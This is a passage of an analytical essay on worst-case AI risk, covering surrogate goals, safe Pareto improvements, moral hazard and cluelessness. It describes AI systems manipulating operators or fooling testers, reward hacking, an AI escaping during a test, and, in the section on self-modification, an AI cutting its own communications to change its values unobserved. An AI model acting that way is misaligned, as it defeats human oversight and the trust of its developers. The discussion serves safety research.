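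Yudkowsky prefers not to give early systems a full description of human values, especially the parts about what is worse than death. He also advises against making them learn human values in general, because an AI that can work out everything people value can also work out what they would most hate. An early AI could instead carry out limited tasks and avoid every side effect that its operators hadn't approved. If the sign of its goal flipped, it might do terrible damage, but nothing in the goal would distinguish torture from death. People who label examples for such an AI could help by marking death and everything worse with the same word, "bad". Gloor agreed in 2018 that early and possibly flawed designs should not try to specify human values fully.

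### The price of leaving human values out

Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* gives further reasons to build AI without models of human preferences or thinking. One is that such models make an AI's work harder to test. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city and the plan looks excellent. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, the plan probably looks good because it is good, but if it has learned what people approve of, the plan may look good only because the AI knows how to impress them. An AI with a good model of human psychology could also manipulate its operators more easily, and a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

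These reasons should appeal to people who care mainly about preventing extinction, since an AI that fools its testers could kill everyone. But Kumar and Garrabrant describe several drawbacks. It isn't obvious how an AI that knows nothing of what people want could bring about a good future, even if it excelled at proving theorems or building things atom by atom. People leave important things out when they write exact instructions, and an AI that understands people can fill the gaps. Modelling humans may also be the best way to do many tasks, in which case developers who avoid it will fall behind.

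It may be impossible to avoid human models completely. A transport system is designed for people, and even abstract puzzles contain clues about whoever wrote them. An AI will also learn about its human supervisors if they judge how it reasons as well as what it produces. Preventing this would mean giving up some of the supervision that alignment relies on.

Suppose that leaving human values out of an AI reduces the chance of vast suffering by 0.01 percentage points, but also reduces the chance of flourishing by 1 percentage point and makes extinction more likely instead. By the acceptance test described earlier, someone would accept this only if they thought vast suffering was at least 100 times as bad as flourishing is good, compared with extinction. Many people who want humanity to survive would object. Baumann's claim that strong trade-offs are unlikely therefore looks doubtful for this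 measure, unless engineers can limit its drawbacks to a short period or a few kinds of system.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive. They write that it is important to model humans very well if modelling them is a good idea, and best not to model them at all if it isn't. These options correspond to the two safe ends of Tomasik's curve.

### Language models that already know human values

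Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers have since trained large language models on enormous amounts of human writing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, these models seem to absorb human values, traits and ways of thinking from it.

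This weakens Baumann's argument that we will design AI from scratch. Today's models learn their personas from human writing, and developers who train for one trait of a persona can, like the dog breeder, bring out the others. The Center thinks this may be why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in general.

The strongest version of Yudkowsky's advice was to build an AI that lacked the information to work out what people would consider worse than death. Language models that have read histories of torture already have plenty of that information. But knowing what people hate is different from having a goal that refers to it, and developers can still avoid telling an AI to maximise a complete account of human values.

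Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives some support to this weaker version. He argues that even an AI with quite alien motivations can follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Small flaws in a goal are dangerous when an AI pursues that goal as hard as it can over the long term, but Carlsmith thinks we don't need to build such systems, particularly at the intermediate levels of ability where AI could help with safety research. If he is right, developers could build a useful AI without including a full account of human values in its goals.

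There is also still a case for withholding information about people from some systems. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and needs almost no information about people. Developers could use specialised systems like this for science and engineering where they work well enough. That would sacrifice fewer benefits than giving up language models, but it would also protect against fewer mistakes.

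For models that do learn from human writing, the Center on Long-Term Risk believes preventing malicious personas probably reduces the risks of both extinction and vast suffering. This seems plausible, since a spiteful AI might kill people or torment them, and hardly anyone wants one. The Center also warns that simple attempts at alignment can backfire. If developers tell a model to be perfectly aligned and then accidentally reward it for breaking the rules, it may become more misaligned than if they had said nothing.

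One response is inoculation prompting, in which developers openly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to treat it as part of its general character. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that Anthropic found the method effective against reward hacking (getting high scores without doing the task properly) and the wider misalignment it can cause. The Center has also studied whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful.

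The research may not apply to much more capable systems. The Center acknowledges that intense training could produce certain traits whatever character a model started with, or that a superintelligent AI could have a character unlike any human's. But the work doesn't require anyone to give up useful knowledge, so supporters of alignment have much less reason to object to it than to an AI that knows nothing about people.

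### Removing the suffering or removing the whole future

Gloor distinguishes ending suffering in a targeted way from preventing both suffering and happiness. One of his examples is a future in which 99% of an enormous population is very well off and 1% suffers greatly. Developers might target the suffering by having an AI check new minds for signs of distress and correct the cause, or they might build an AI that never creates minds, which would also prevent the happiness of the 99%.

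Suppose each happy life counts as 1 and each miserable life as −w. If one person in every 100 is miserable, the future is worth 99 − w per 100 people. If the AI makes the miserable person happy, the value rises to 100, which is an improvement even for someone who counts only happiness. If the AI creates nobody, the value is zero, which is an improvement only if w is greater than 99.

A classical utilitarian would therefore accept only the targeted measure. Someone who gives suffering 200 times the weight of happiness would accept both but prefer the targeted one. A strict negative utilitarian would choose whichever measure more reliably prevented suffering, and would be indifferent if both prevented all of it. Antinatalists like Benatar would prefer the empty future.

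The same distinction affects how easily people who want a flourishing future can accept Yudkowsky's advice to leave human values out of early AI systems. An AI that knows little about human values is unlikely to build a utopia. They lose very little if they use such an AI for a few decades and then build something better, but they may lose almost everything they hoped for if the first powerful AI permanently controls the future.

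### Measures that help with both

Sotala and Gloor expected some ordinary AI safety work to prevent vast suffering too. The best example may be corrigibility, which goes further than interruptibility by letting people correct the AI as well as stop it. If the AI's values are almost right, this gives people more time to notice and fix the mistake. Gloor also saw promise in AI that does what a human supervisor would approve of after thinking for a very long time, because hasty approval is more likely to allow a serious error.

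An early AI with limited goals could also give people more time to work on alignment and check it carefully. Gloor suggested using such a system to make the world more stable and prevent arms races, without giving it a full account of human values. He thought that policies to prevent arms races would be especially good for reducing suffering and also good from every other perspective. Rivals in a race have a reason to release a system before testing it properly, which makes both extinction and near misses more likely.

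Even a correctable and perfectly aligned AI can cause vast suffering if the people in charge are cruel. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. An AI that reliably does what people want will also do what a sadist wants. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this, and they recommend combining alignment with robustness, good governance and AI control (limiting the damage an AI can do even if it is misaligned). These measures could help with both aims, but good governance is important because a cruel government could also use control methods to keep its AI obedient.

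Gloor expected the best approaches for reaching utopia to overlap a great deal with those for avoiding the worst outcomes, because careful engineers already want several layers of protection for unfamiliar, complicated problems. But he warned that the overlap might shrink if AI safety researchers came under strong pressure because they expected powerful AI soon.

Suppose researchers have only a year left and two unfinished methods. The first tries to give an AI human values in full, and has a 60% chance of leading to flourishing, a 39.5% chance of extinction and a 0.5% chance of vast suffering. The second gives the AI only limited goals, and has a 50% chance of flourishing, a 50% chance of extinction and no chance of vast suffering. Anyone who thinks that, compared with extinction, vast suffering is more than 20 times as bad as flourishing is good should choose the second method. Everyone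 else should choose the first, except those who would rather humanity died out. With another ten years, researchers might be able to remove the sign errors and other near misses from the first method, and most of these people could then support it.

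## When a milder worst case makes disasters more likely

A fail-safe measure makes a failure of AI less terrible, but developers who know about it may test less carefully, and an AI that knows about it may take a harder line in a negotiation. Economists call this moral hazard, and a standard example is a driver who takes less care after buying insurance. If the effect is strong enough, the measure can leave even its supporters worse off.

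### Severity and probability

Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and then creating 1,000 units of suffering. A safeguard would reduce the suffering to 100 units, but developers would rely on it and become careless, which would raise the chance of disaster to 3%. Expected suffering would fall from 10 units to 3, so someone who simply adds up suffering would accept the safeguard, and would do so as long as the chance of disaster stayed below 10%.

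The people the AI would kill have a good reason to refuse the safeguard. They die in either kind of failure, and the safeguard makes their deaths three times as likely. Someone who cares about both suffering and survival has to weigh the 7 units of expected suffering it prevents against the 2 percentage points of extinction risk it adds. They should accept it only if losing humanity's future is no worse than 350 units of suffering, because 2% of 350 is 7.

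A backup goal that takes over by mistake also moves probability from flourishing to extinction. Engineers might find that technical fault by testing the backup goal, but they can't find carelessness that way, because it depends on how other people react.

Some measures give people little reason to take more risks. If a dummy goal takes effect only after everyone is dead, developers who want to live have to be just as careful as before. Moral hazard is a more serious problem for measures that make threats and conflicts milder, because the parties expect to survive and can take the reduced harm into account when they bargain.

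### Two AIs that insist or concede

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Two AIs are dividing something worth 100. Each must choose whether to insist on a larger share or concede, without knowing what the other will choose. If both concede, they get 50 each. If only one insists, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both insist, they fight and each loses C.

Let p be the chance that the other AI insists. An AI that concedes can expect 50(1 − p) + 40p, and one that insists can expect 60(1 − p) − Cp. These are equal when

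p = 10/(50 + C)

If both AIs insist with this probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. The table shows what happens when the loss from conflict falls from 950 to 50.

| Situation | Chance that each insists | Chance of conflict | Expected loss from conflict, per AI | Average result, per AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict costs 950 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.095 | 49.9 |
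| Conflict costs 50, and the AIs adjust | 10% | 1% | 0.5 | 49.0 |
| Conflict costs 50, and demands stay the same | 1% | 0.01% | 0.005 | 49.99 |

When the AIs adjust, conflict becomes 100 times more likely but the loss it causes is only 19 times smaller, so the expected loss rises about fivefold. A loss of 50 per conflict gives the highest possible expected loss here. To bring the expected loss back below 0.095, the loss per conflict would have to fall below about 2.6, a reduction of more than 99.7%.

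Even then, the AIs and someone who adds up suffering could disagree. If the loss from conflict were only 1, the expected loss would be about 0.04, less than half the original figure. If that loss consists of suffering, that person would approve of the change. But the AIs would fight so often that each would get only about 48 on average, so both would prefer the original situation.

Real AIs might not behave this way. The game has two other equilibria, in which one AI always insists and the other always concedes. Conflict never happens in those, so its cost makes no difference. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) calls the problem of choosing between equilibria "unsolved and arguably unsolvable". A 2026 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page argues that assuming agents play an equilibrium at all is confused. The example therefore shows only that the benefit of a milder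 conflict can depend heavily on whether it changes the parties' demands, and the figures in the second row are not a forecast.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant to secure the last row of the table. Baumann introduced the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an extortion case. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.

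Now suppose Bob makes his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. But if the agent refuses, she burns her own money and Bob loses nothing.

The agent has to care about the burned money to the right degree. If it cares less than it does about the advertisements, Alice will go back to threatening those. If it cares much more, it will give in more often, and threatening Bob will become more profitable. If it cares exactly as much, Alice has no reason to prefer either threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, which might lead Alice to demand very slightly more. Oesterheld and colleagues mention the alternative of making the agent a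 little less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob's agent will refuse more of her real threats than before.

Alice must also believe that the agent really has this goal. A decoy such as Yudkowsky's sheets of paper would protect people from threats only if it were equally convincing.

### Bargaining as if the stakes were the same

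Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. If both send an army to claim it, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament trusts its commission but can't predict what it will decide.

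The parliaments could tell the commissions not to raise armies and to send only the country's leader to make any demand. If both leaders demand the desert, each commission must treat the clash as if it were as bad as a war. For example, the parliaments might pay the commissioners according to these artificial values. The commissions then have the same reasons for caution as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever the countries would have gone to war, their leaders now have a harmless dispute instead.

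Each country's instruction has to depend on the other country giving a matching one. Otherwise, one of them could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions very weak, and they do seem weaker than a prediction of what the commissions will demand. But the second fails if the commissioners can't take an artificial loss as seriously as a war.

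In the example with two AIs, a similar agreement would replace the real conflict with one that causes a loss of 50, while the AIs would bargain as if the loss were still 950. The last row of the table shows the result.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study how often such agreements are possible. If the two AIs can only insist, concede and pay each other, every peaceful result adds up to 100, so any payment that makes one better off makes the other worse off. By one of the paper's theorems, payments alone can't produce a safe Pareto improvement in this case.

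However, the AIs could sell a contract to an outsider. They would agree that if both insist, they will divide the 100 peacefully and then pay the outsider 2,000 between them, which leaves each at −950, the same as if they had fought. An outsider who expects this to happen 0.01% of the time should be willing to pay up to 0.2 for the contract. If the AIs split that payment, their average result rises from 49.9 to 50, and they never fight.

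The scheme has demanding conditions. The outsider can't influence the negotiation, the AIs can't make other commitments before the sale, and the price has to stay hidden until they have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume the parties can pay any amount, but two AIs arguing over 100 may not be able to pay 2,000.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of agreement on random two-player games, but not the scheme with an outsider. They generated 50,000 games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Safe Pareto improvements were substantially more common, and brought larger gains, when the players could pay each other. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because each player could ask for more of the gains.

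### When each side would agree

An agreement can fail because someone doesn't want to join, even if it would benefit everyone who joins. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when each party would choose to take part for its own reasons. It models parties that bargain through computer programs that can read each other's code.

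In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Each employer has a favourite slot worth 3 to them and 1 to the other, and a third slot is worth 1 to both. If both assistants insist on their employer's favourite, there is no meeting and neither employer gets anything. If the assistants are programs that can renegotiate, they would first check whether their ordinary strategies lead to this failure and, if so, switch to the third slot.

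The parties might want different fallbacks, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable results that depends on the other program. Under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each party is always willing to accept a fallback that gives everyone at least as much as they would get from their least favourite efficient deal. A deal is efficient if no other result is better for one party without being worse for another. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each employer at least 1.

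For the two AIs that can insist or concede, the guaranteed minimum would be 40 each, far better than losing 950. But an AI would then have nothing to lose by insisting. Against a rival that insisted, it would get 40 whether it insisted or conceded, and against a rival that conceded, it would get 60 by insisting and 50 by conceding. If both AIs reasoned this way, both would always insist, and each would get 40 instead of an average of almost 50.

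DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this by assuming, in effect, that nobody will bargain harder because they are offered a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges in its agenda that one of their algorithms "invites exploitation" because it offers the fallback unconditionally. The likely solution is to offer it only to a party that doesn't bargain harder because of it, though the Center still needs to confirm that this works.

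The agenda gives two definitions of not bargaining harder. Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the agreement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would not join.

An AI can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose one of the two AIs expects its rival to accept the fallback and therefore decides to insist whatever happens. It insists even if the rival turns out not to have joined, so its demands don't depend on participation. But if it had known that the rival would not join, it would have insisted only 1% of the time. If the rival hasn't joined and still insists 1% of the time, the first AI's attempt to make conflict milder raises the chance of the worst conflict, a loss of 950, from 0.01%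 to 1%.

This seems like a strong reason to want foreknowledge independence, at least when some parties may not join, though the agenda leaves open whether it is necessary. Foreknowledge independence may also be harder to achieve, because developers who expect to use surrogate goals later could start taking bigger risks years earlier.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' proofs assume that all parties commit independently, but in practice one AI might announce its demands first and leave the other to respond. Each party also has to verify what the others' programs would have done in other circumstances, which may be impossible for a neural network. Surrogate goals might avoid that difficulty, because a rival would only need to check that the AI has the new goal. But they arguably work only if the AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that makes its demands first and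 adopts the surrogate goal afterwards has nothing of its own at risk when it decides how much to demand.

A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda asked for a list of example scenarios in which safe Pareto improvements should help. Such a list would also help outsiders judge who might lose from these improvements.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used the language model GPT-4 to generate scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 101. Each scenario has an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as to spend the money baking pineapple pizzas. A model with a successful surrogate goal should give in to the money-burning threat as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary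 one, and should ignore the pointless threat.

Simply explaining the surrogate goal to a model and asking it to comply worked poorly. Training a model on example responses worked much better, and so did a three-step method. The model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally answers the rewritten threat in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in.

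The researchers also checked whether the models started to give weight to burning money when nobody was making a threat. In 1,216 such scenarios, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5%, depending on the model, while training changed them by about 9%.

These results are encouraging but limited. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. They could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might respond to hostile advertisements with its own campaign. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. The experiments also measured only how the target responds, not whether people like Alice would switch to harmless threats or make more threats overall.

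There is less evidence about newer models. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports informally that current models are "mostly poor" at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a way to test models for clear mistakes. The Center warns in its agenda that such mistakes may be rare, and that results from today's models may not apply to future ones.

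### Better for everyone at the table

A safe Pareto improvement benefits all the parties to a negotiation, but that doesn't make it acceptable to almost all moral views. If two gangs settle a war over territory, both gain, but the shopkeepers they extort may not.

The same could happen with AIs. In one of the agenda's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a powerful successor. If they can't agree, one will trigger a doomsday device. Both would do better to agree that if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device. Most people would prefer that too, since they might survive. But if either agent would fill space with suffering minds, someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might prefer the device.

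Misaligned AIs can also benefit. The agenda describes this as an advantage, because a misaligned AI has no clear reason to sabotage research that would help it. People who want such an AI to lose might see this as a drawback, although they would still want to avoid a war that killed them.

Another moral objection to surrogate goals is that they leave an extortionist's chances of success unchanged. Someone who thinks it is wrong to give in to extortion might want AIs to refuse every threat. Oesterheld and colleagues see it as an advantage that surrogate goals don't harm the threatener, whereas refusing threats would. But an AI can have a surrogate goal and still refuse threats. Bob's agent could refuse every threat and still benefit if Alice burned money instead of attacking his business.

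These objections don't show that many value systems would reject safe Pareto improvements. Wars and carried-out threats harm bystanders too, and most people would welcome fewer of them.

### Letting an AI change its own values

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that ordinary safety rules could prevent AIs from adopting surrogate goals. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, and the surviving AIs could keep threatening what one another had been built to care about. The Center suggests an exception that would let an AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't check in with humans, and says this would add "minimal misalignment risk".

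That seems right if humans are extinct, because they have no control left to lose. But an AI might also be unable to reach anyone during a network failure or while running equipment in deep space. It would have to decide for itself whether people were out of reach and whether its new goal was only a surrogate. An AI that wanted different values could misjudge both questions in its own favour, or cut off its own communications.

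The exception would also make violations harder to detect. Under a complete ban, monitors who find that an AI has changed its values know that something has gone wrong. With the exception, they would have to work out whether the change was legitimate, which might take time they don't have.

People who care most about keeping control of AI could therefore reject the exception even if they have no objection to surrogate goals. Developers could avoid much of the disagreement by choosing and testing a surrogate goal before they release the AI. This would also ensure that the AI had the goal before it made any commitments. But the developers would have to guess what the AI's enemies might threaten, while an AI that could adopt new surrogate goals could respond to threats nobody had foreseen.

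### Failures that come later and do more damage

Safety measures might also make disasters worse by postponing them. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI development to a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, which might then kill her instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

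Cappelen and colleagues make the same argument about AI with four premises. First, a serious failure will certainly happen. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. Third, safety measures make us expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure. Fourth, we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse. It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument for a very implausible conclusion, though they find it hard to refute.

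One reply, which they call optimism, is that safety will improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. They doubt this because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and because near-perfect safety requires great precision, which causing damage does not. More powerful AI could help with safety, but even a brief lapse might be disastrous.

The argument can still hold even if failure isn't certain. Suppose an early failure would cause 10 units of damage and a later one would cause 100. If the early failure is otherwise certain, postponing it reduces the expected damage only if the later failure has less than a 10% chance of happening.

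Another reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, saving it means that the first successful attack will be on the town and will kill more people than an attack on the village would have. But we should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they argue that AI may be different because an early disaster could lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one.

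Value systems can also disagree about the delay. If a catastrophe that would have killed eight billion people happens 20 years later, those people gain up to 160 billion years of life in total. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept a considerably worse catastrophe in exchange, but someone who cares mainly about preventing vast suffering would not if the more powerful AI could spread suffering across many more planets.

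Fail-safe measures belong to a third reply, mitigation, which means reducing the damage a failure causes. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary mitigation, but they argue that it can change when failures occur. It might delay them, or make both very early and very late failures more likely. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 5 causes 25 units of damage. An equal chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but causes 41 units on average.

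This is a weaker argument against fail-safe measures than against ordinary safety work. Unlike chalk, which helps the climber go higher, a dummy goal doesn't help an AI avoid failure. It could postpone failure only indirectly, for example by reassuring developers or investors who would otherwise have stopped. If the developers then built a system capable of 100 units of damage instead of 10, a safeguard that prevented 80% of the damage would leave 20 units, twice the original 10, while one that prevented 95% would leave 5.

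Cappelen and colleagues also grant that some measures both prevent failures and soften them. They compare these to handles fixed to the cliff, which make the climb easier but give the climber something to grab as she falls. Interruptibility is an example, because people could stop an AI before a disaster or partway through one. Such measures may be worth having even if they let developers build more powerful systems.

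### Milder failures as weaker warnings

People often take a danger seriously only after it has hurt someone. Cappelen and colleagues consider whether a bad enough first failure would end dangerous AI development for good, while a milder one would not. They call this hope "somewhat naive" but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

If the hope is justified, people have a reason to object to measures that make early failures milder. For example, an AI might escape during a test and, because its makers gave it a dummy goal, spend a week sorting numbers instead of tormenting thousands of simulated animals. The public would hear about a harmless malfunction, and the company would build a more powerful system that it might otherwise have abandoned.

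Nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, so this objection doesn't apply to measures that only affect what an AI does after human extinction. Letting victims suffer to frighten others into acting is also hard to justify, especially without good evidence that they would act. Developers could preserve much of the warning by reporting what the AI would probably have done without the safeguard, as airlines report near collisions. But a company that wants to keep building has a reason to describe the week of sorting numbers as proof that its safeguards work.

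## Whether the direction of a measure's effects can be known

People who want the same future can disagree about whether a mild AI failure would make companies more careful or more confident, so they can also disagree about whether making early failures milder is a good idea. If nobody can tell whether a measure helps or harms by the standards of a value system, we can't say the measure satisfies that value system.

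### Agreeing on the aim and knowing the effects

Researchers sometimes call a measure "robust" because people with very different values would all like its effects, and sometimes because it would probably do good even if some of our beliefs about its effects were wrong.

If everyone in a valley wants fewer floods, they would all welcome a dam that prevented them, but the engineers may not know whether a particular dam will hold or burst. Draining the valley's lake has the opposite problem, because everyone knows what it would do but the fishermen strongly oppose it.

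Gloor's claim about "virtually all" value systems concerns agreement about values, as does the earlier proof about measures that only make vast suffering less likely. That proof takes the measures' effects as given.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their consequences. Even trivial actions can affect who is born, so their unforeseen consequences may matter far more than the ones we foresee. In 2016, Hilary Greaves described a harder case, complex cluelessness, in which we have reasons to expect good long-term effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them.

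*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example from Mogensen. A donor can either pay for nets that protect children from malaria or help grant wishes to critically ill children. The nets save lives, and the larger population that results might speed up economic development, or it might use up resources and make politics less stable. If these later effects matter most, the donor may have no idea which donation is better.

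DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that our uncertainty about the long-term future is worse than ordinary uncertainty. Someone who rolls a die can list the possible results, but we have never thought of many of the ways the long-term future could go, and we can describe others only vaguely. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. For example, someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to speed up superintelligent AI so that it could prevent other catastrophes.

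DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises. The first is that to prefer an action for its overall consequences, we need some reason to think that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. The second is that we have no such reason if our picture of the consequences is too vague, and the third is that our picture is that vague. DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everyone's welfare, however distant they are, gives us no reason to prefer any action over any other.

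This conclusion affects people whose values extend to other galaxies, and they are the people with the most reason to care about worst-case AI safety. It doesn't affect every value system, since someone can still avoid lying or look after their family without knowing what will happen in other galaxies.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be very hard without being hopeless. DiGiovanni's claim requires that nobody could form a reasonable expectation about the answer, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni replies to similar objections that a comparison becomes hopeless only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that everyday decisions usually don't depend on such choices. This test is sensible, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary.

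The dispute is still open. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that a competition for critiques of the cluelessness argument attracted 76 essays. The judges awarded several prizes but withheld one worth up to $50,000. The withheld prize is weak evidence that the critics failed, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

### A verdict that depends on a guess

Suppose that a measure reduces the chance of vast suffering by 0.1 percentage points. It could also change the chance of extinction by anywhere from −0.2 to +1.0 points, and nobody has good grounds for a narrower range. The chance of flourishing would therefore change by anywhere from +0.3 to −0.9 points. The table again counts flourishing as 1, extinction as 0, and vast suffering as −1 or −100.

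| Value system | Change if extinction risk falls by 0.2 | Change if extinction risk rises by 1.0 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | +0.4 | −0.8 | Unclear |
| Weights suffering 100 times | +10.3 | +9.1 | Accepts |

Under the symmetric value system, the measure is acceptable only if it raises extinction risk by no more than 0.2 points. Anyone who thinks vast suffering is at least nine times as bad as flourishing is good can accept the measure without knowing how it affects extinction risk.

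Someone with symmetric values could make a best guess. Considering only the two ends of the range, they should accept the measure if they think the better end is more than two-thirds likely. DiGiovanni objects that they may have no reason to say 70% rather than 60%. A small improvement to the measure wouldn't settle whether its effect is good or bad. If engineers found a way to move another 0.1 points from extinction to flourishing, the result would still range from −0.7 to +0.5.

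The verdict is clear for the strongly downside-focused system only because the example assumes that the measure makes vast suffering less likely. If the measure might instead raise that risk by 0.02 points, the possible loss would be 2, and no change in extinction risk within the range could offset it. People with different values therefore need to know different things before they can accept the same measure.

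Someone who can't tell whether a measure does harm has no clear objection to it, but they may have no clear objection to banning it either. Under the rule that Kollin and colleagues use for ordinary consequentialists, an option is permissible unless another is clearly better, so this person may adopt the measure or reject it. If a measure is "unobjectionable" only in this sense, that is a weak reason to adopt it, and ignorance does little to help Gloor's case.

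### Does AI safety work reduce suffering on balance?

In an online debate in 2021, people worried about s-risks asked why they should expect any particular AI safety work to reduce those risks more than it increased them. The work may leave survivors who later create vast suffering, and it may produce AI systems that care more about sentient beings and therefore create more of them. Without the work, an AI with no interest in minds might cause only a benign failure.

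One answer was that such an indifferent AI is an unlikely alternative. Everyone wants AI to do what they ask, so developers will try the obvious techniques even without safety researchers. The defender of safety work compared this to throwing darts, where the bullseye is an AI with the right goals, some other parts of the board are near misses, and the wall is an indifferent AI. If developers will hit the board anyway, improving their aim should help.

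The critic asked why moving an AI closer to human values would stop being dangerous once it was already fairly close. The closer AI might still create more sentient beings or have more conflicts with other AIs. In the earlier two-step model of alignment, the answer depends on the chance of success at each step, and more research reduces expected suffering once that chance exceeds 45%. The defender would be right if ordinary commercial work raised the chance above that level, but the model's numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones.

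The defender also argued that some planning is better than none. If one team spends an hour studying the rules of a new board game while an equally skilled team watches television, we should bet on the first team. The critic accepted that private thinking is mostly harmless but worried that published work on teaching AI human values could help someone build a risky system, even if the researchers eventually advised against building it. The board game comparison also favors the defender's argument, because the players have the rules and agree on what counts as winning.

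The most useful part of the debate distinguished two kinds of research. Some research, such as analyzing what happens if the sign of an AI's goal flips, is good by some plausible values and harmless by all the others. Other research is good by some values and bad by others. Both sides agreed that each kind exists, but the defender thought most technical safety work was of the harmless kind, while the critic thought very little of it was. For Gloor's claim to hold, fail-safe measures must be of the harmless kind, and the debate gives some support for this in the case of work on sign errors.

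The defender suggested that a clear, specific benefit should count for more than a vague worry that anything could happen. A firefighter, for example, doesn't hold back water because wetting a wall might have unknown effects. This seems right, but many worries about worst-case measures are specific, such as the worry that a backup goal will take over by mistake.

### Targeted and broad measures

A targeted measure is meant to block one route to disaster, while a broad one is meant to improve society's values or institutions in general. DiGiovanni suggests in the beginner's guide that targeted measures are generally less likely to backfire because they change fewer things, and we can understand those things better.

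Broad measures can go wrong in many ways. If campaigners persuade people to care about more kinds of sentient beings, future societies might value those beings so much that they create huge numbers of them, some with miserable lives. If people lobby against space exploration because they fear it would lead to suffering, its supporters may lobby harder for it, and both sides may waste their efforts.

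Whether a measure is targeted depends partly on how people use and describe it. For example, giving a test system a dummy goal looks targeted when a laboratory does it quietly, because little else changes. If the laboratory advertises it, investors, regulators and rival companies may all react, even though the code is the same.

A targeted measure can have a large effect even if it changes few things, since one wrong sign in an AI's goal could matter enormously. It also relies on a particular theory of how things will go wrong, and may achieve nothing if that theory is mistaken. DiGiovanni thinks broad measures have an advantage here, but leaves open which kind does better when we are this uncertain.

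A measure that achieves nothing, however, is much less of a problem for Gloor's claim than one that backfires. Targeted measures are therefore more likely to be "unobjectionable", even if some turn out to be useless.

### Goals that last

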